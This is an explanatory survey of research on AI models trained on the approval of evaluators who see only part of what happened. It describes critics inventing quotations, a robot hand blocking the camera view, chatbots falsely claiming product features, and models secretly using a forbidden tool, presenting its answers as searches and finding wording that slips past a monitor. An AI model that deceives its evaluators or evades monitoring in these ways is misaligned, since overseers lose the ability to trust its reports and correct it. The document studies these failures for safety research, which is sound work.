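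However, the critic did not become honest. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to find fault with them, often over ambiguities in the problem's wording. When the researchers set no word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for this weakness. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

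## Models trained on the approval of evaluators who see only part

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains models on people's judgments of the models' outputs, and developers have used it for chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The main model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model saves people a lot of work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a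 simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

Training on approval measures only whether evaluators prefer an output, not whether it is right. If evaluators can't see part of what matters, a model can do that part badly and still score well.

### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

The same announcement describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched it through a camera and couldn't judge depth. A hand between the camera and the ball looked much like a hand holding the ball, so evaluators approved of it, and the robot learned to put its hand there.

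The robot didn't need to know what evaluators could see to learn to block their view. If some of its early movements happened to block the view and evaluators preferred those clips, training would have made such movements more common. The raters of OpenAI's book summaries also had a limited view, since they saw only the passage that the model had seen.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth. OpenAI could make this fix because somebody had noticed the trick. A developer who relied on the same camera view might have recorded a successful grasp.

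### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases. Let $s$ stand for everything that happens when a model does a task. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a camera image or a log file. Different events can produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to form a belief about what happened. Let $B(s' \mid O(s))$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a possible course of events $s'$, and let $G(s')$ be how good those events would be. The evaluator then values the observation at

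$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The evaluator's approval, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the real value $G$. It therefore favors the behavior with the highest average approval, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not be the behavior with the highest average value, $J$.

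Suppose a model can install some software in two ways. Method A succeeds 70% of the time and always shows the result. Method B succeeds 50% of the time and shows the result only when it succeeds. When the evaluator sees no result, they think there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded.

| | Real success rate | Score if the evaluator reads silence as 90% likely success | Score if the evaluator knows that silence means failure |
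|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Half of B's attempts visibly succeed and score 1. The other half fail silently and score 0.9, so B averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Training on this evaluator's approval would replace the better method with the worse one. Even a much less trusting evaluator would score B higher, as long as they thought a silent attempt had more than a 40% chance of having succeeded.

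The evaluator's 90% confidence that a silent installation succeeded may have been accurate before training, since many programs print nothing when all goes well. But training a model on approval based on that belief makes silent failures more common, so a cue can lose its value because evaluators relied on it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's errors into two averages. $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what the model did, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and $E^-$ is the same for underestimates. The gap between approval and real value is the difference between them:

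$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

A model shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference behavior if it increases both overestimation and approval. Method B does this relative to method A, raising $E^+$ from 0 to 0.45 and approval from 0.70 to 0.95. The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything.

*Overjustification* means reducing an evaluator's underestimation in a way that lowers real value. Suppose a third method succeeds 70% of the time and prints only errors, but the evaluator suspects that silence means the model skipped the job, and so gives a silent run only a 50% chance of success. The method scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A fourth method succeeds equally often but proves each success with a long log that the user doesn't want, which lowers the value of a success from 1 to 0.8. It scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the evaluator prefers it, although the quiet method was worth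 0.70. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem compares the behavior that evaluators like best with the behavior that is actually best, in cases where neither ranks first by both measures. If the same events always produce the same observation, the behavior evaluators favor must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best behavior.

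The theorem holds because the favored behavior has higher approval than the best one but lower real value, so its gap between approval and value must be larger. By the equation above, the gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who understands everything they see, so lack of access is the evaluator's only limitation.

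### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

An obvious remedy is a more suspicious evaluator. One of Lang and colleagues' examples shows how suspicious the evaluator would have to be. A model tries to install a software package called CUDA and can add an instruction that discards error messages. A visible failure costs 5 points, a hidden failure costs 5 + $r$ (where $r$ is a penalty for hiding it), and not trying costs nothing. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator gives probability $p$ to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the model didn't try. Silence therefore costs $p(5 + r)$ in the evaluator's eyes, and hiding failures pays unless

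$$p > \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With a penalty of one point, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that silence concealed a failure. With no penalty, no amount of suspicion would be enough. In simulated training, the model's behavior changed exactly where this formula predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the installation is so likely to fail that the model should not attempt it, doing nothing is correct but also leaves an empty log. A very suspicious evaluator mistakes the empty log for a sign of a hidden failure and marks the model down, so the model learns to attempt the installation where the evaluator can see.

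The evaluator needs to know what the observation indicates when it comes from this particular model. Lang and colleagues show that approval equals real value, on average, if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model behaves. Such an evaluator could score method B correctly without looking at the log, by giving every attempt 0.5. Those scores wouldn't separate its successes from its failures, but they would be calibrated, which is enough to choose between two methods. The researchers call this case unrealistic because evaluators rarely know how a model behaves, especially while training is changing it.

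The training algorithm could instead correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong behavior, giving an algorithm the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. The algorithm found the best behavior in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the model had been set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show which setting was better. The correction also requires knowing what evaluators believe about things they can't see, which nobody has measured for a real group of raters.

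### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

When an evaluator firmly judges each answer right or wrong, the average overestimate is the share of outputs that are false positives. If training raises approval without raising accuracy, evaluators are accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the first effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The evaluators were limited mainly by time. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer and its argument for that answer. They had the passage, from the QuALITY collection that debate researchers also use, but not enough time to read it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could test it themselves.

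The researchers trained small models on three kinds of reward. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

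| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

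The models' accuracy barely improved, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward model and by 18.3 in programming. The error rate of 58.5% is higher than a coin toss would give, partly because Wen and colleagues counted undecided evaluators as rejecting the answer.

Evaluators used their full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness does not explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse at judging, depending on the comparison. In the reading task, more evaluators became completely certain that wrong answers were right, but the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "50%", so their ratings are not true probabilities.

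The evaluators' comments suggest why the trained models were more convincing. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive, including economic statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

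### The bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that "major bugs" may explain much of the result. They had originally planned to build on the experiment. They found three main problems:

- *The reward models couldn't see the passage.* In the reading task, they scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument. The first reward model had also learned from examples without passages. Neither could check an answer, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right.
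- *The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage.* The code cut each passage after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to check, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question.
- *The code also cut off programming problems.* About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and lost their endings. A limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged it to write dense code.

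In the reading task, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so there was little left to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the models chose a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both the trained model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. The corrected experiment did not support the claim that RLHF had taught the model to mislead.

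To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages were responsible for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so either the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove it. This suggests that the pattern was fragile. However, their criterion requires accuracy to fall, so it would miss a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at 50%, even though such a model would also mislead people.

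Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They said they had withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who lack the time to check a long text, as in earlier debate experiments where judges could not see the story. They added that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentions neither choice. They also pointed out that judges in the debate experiments had help that these reward models lacked, such as software that verified quotations.

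The critics have the stronger case about what the experiment represents. Developers may well use graders that can't check an answer, but they would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. The reading results show what happens when neither the model nor its grader can see the source, so they are poor evidence about RLHF in general.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the measurements of people, so those results need to be considered separately. Real readers who had the passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The 24.1-point increase came from the first reward model, which the critics did not retest, although it had the same blind spot.

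The criticisms weaken the programming result least. Its reward was modelled on a real weakness, people's reliance on a few simple tests, and correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). Even the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off texts explained most of the effect. But the result comes from only ten students, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on any of these experiments.

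### Shoppers who learn the outcome later

In newer experiments, the trained model has the facts and only the evaluator lacks them, which avoids the main problem with the reading task. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shoppers and rated the chatbot.

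When these simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had that resolution, although neither did. The researchers then trained other chatbots on ratings that simulated shoppers gave only after learning whether their purchase met their needs. False promises no longer earned higher ratings, because the chatbot's description of a product couldn't change what the shopper later found out about it.

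The researchers tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. Satisfied people had generally made better decisions with one chatbot, but satisfaction had no detectable relationship to decision quality with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. The differences are large, but the test used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots were small.

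Many of the same researchers studied the chatbots' claims more closely in a later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They varied the information a chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted, then recorded how often it told the customer that the product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
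|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer can use these figures to work out how far to trust a claim. Suppose half of the products have the feature and the chatbot has correct information about every product. When the chatbot said a product had the feature, it was right 88% of the time before training and 59% after, little better than the 50% the customer could have assumed without asking. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims depended less on its beliefs.

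### Rewards for the final answer alone

Developers often avoid relying on human approval by rewarding answers that match an answer key. This prevents persuasive wrong answers from earning a reward, but it doesn't check how the model reached the answer. *ContextRL* (2026) used a reward model with additional context to examine about 230,000 responses from one round of training, and reports that 8.9% reached the right answer through mistaken reasoning. An answer key would have rewarded those responses.

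*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the part evaluators can't see includes a way to cheat. Three small models answered questions by searching for information, but they could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. They used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions before training, and on at least 99.7% after training that rewarded only the final result. On 5% to 15% of questions, they also presented the tool's answer as the result of an ordinary search.

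The paper states that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in all three of its tasks, but its results don't support this. In a role-playing task, deception by the largest model fell from 69.0% to 30.9%.

Adding a second model to monitor the full record of each attempt did not reliably help. With a fixed monitor that penalized suspected deception, two of the three models still used the forbidden tool almost every time, and the third used it on 37.0% of questions. Li and colleagues report that cheating declined at first, then returned as the models found wording that got past the monitor.

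Training was more successful when the monitor also kept learning and had to support its accusations by identifying the suspicious behavior, quoting evidence from the record and explaining the connection. A program checked that the quotations were real, and another model judged whether they supported the accusation. Use of the forbidden tool fell to 0.0% for all three models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. A smaller, weaker monitor did just as well against the largest model.

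Without the check on quotations, the judging model accepted about half of the monitor's false accusations, and the trained model went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. As in debates about hidden stories, verified quotations let a limited judge check part of what an adviser said. But while a monitor can quote the line in the record where a model used a forbidden tool, it may have nothing to quote when a model leaves out an important fact.

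A model could learn many separate tricks of this kind, or it could learn to work out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker. Reward-seekers are hard to identify, because a model that adopts a grader's preferences might only be assuming that users share them. The researchers therefore trained models to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the user another. A reward-seeker should then do what it believes the grader wants. The researchers suggest that the method could also measure other tendencies that are hard to test because models can recognize a test.
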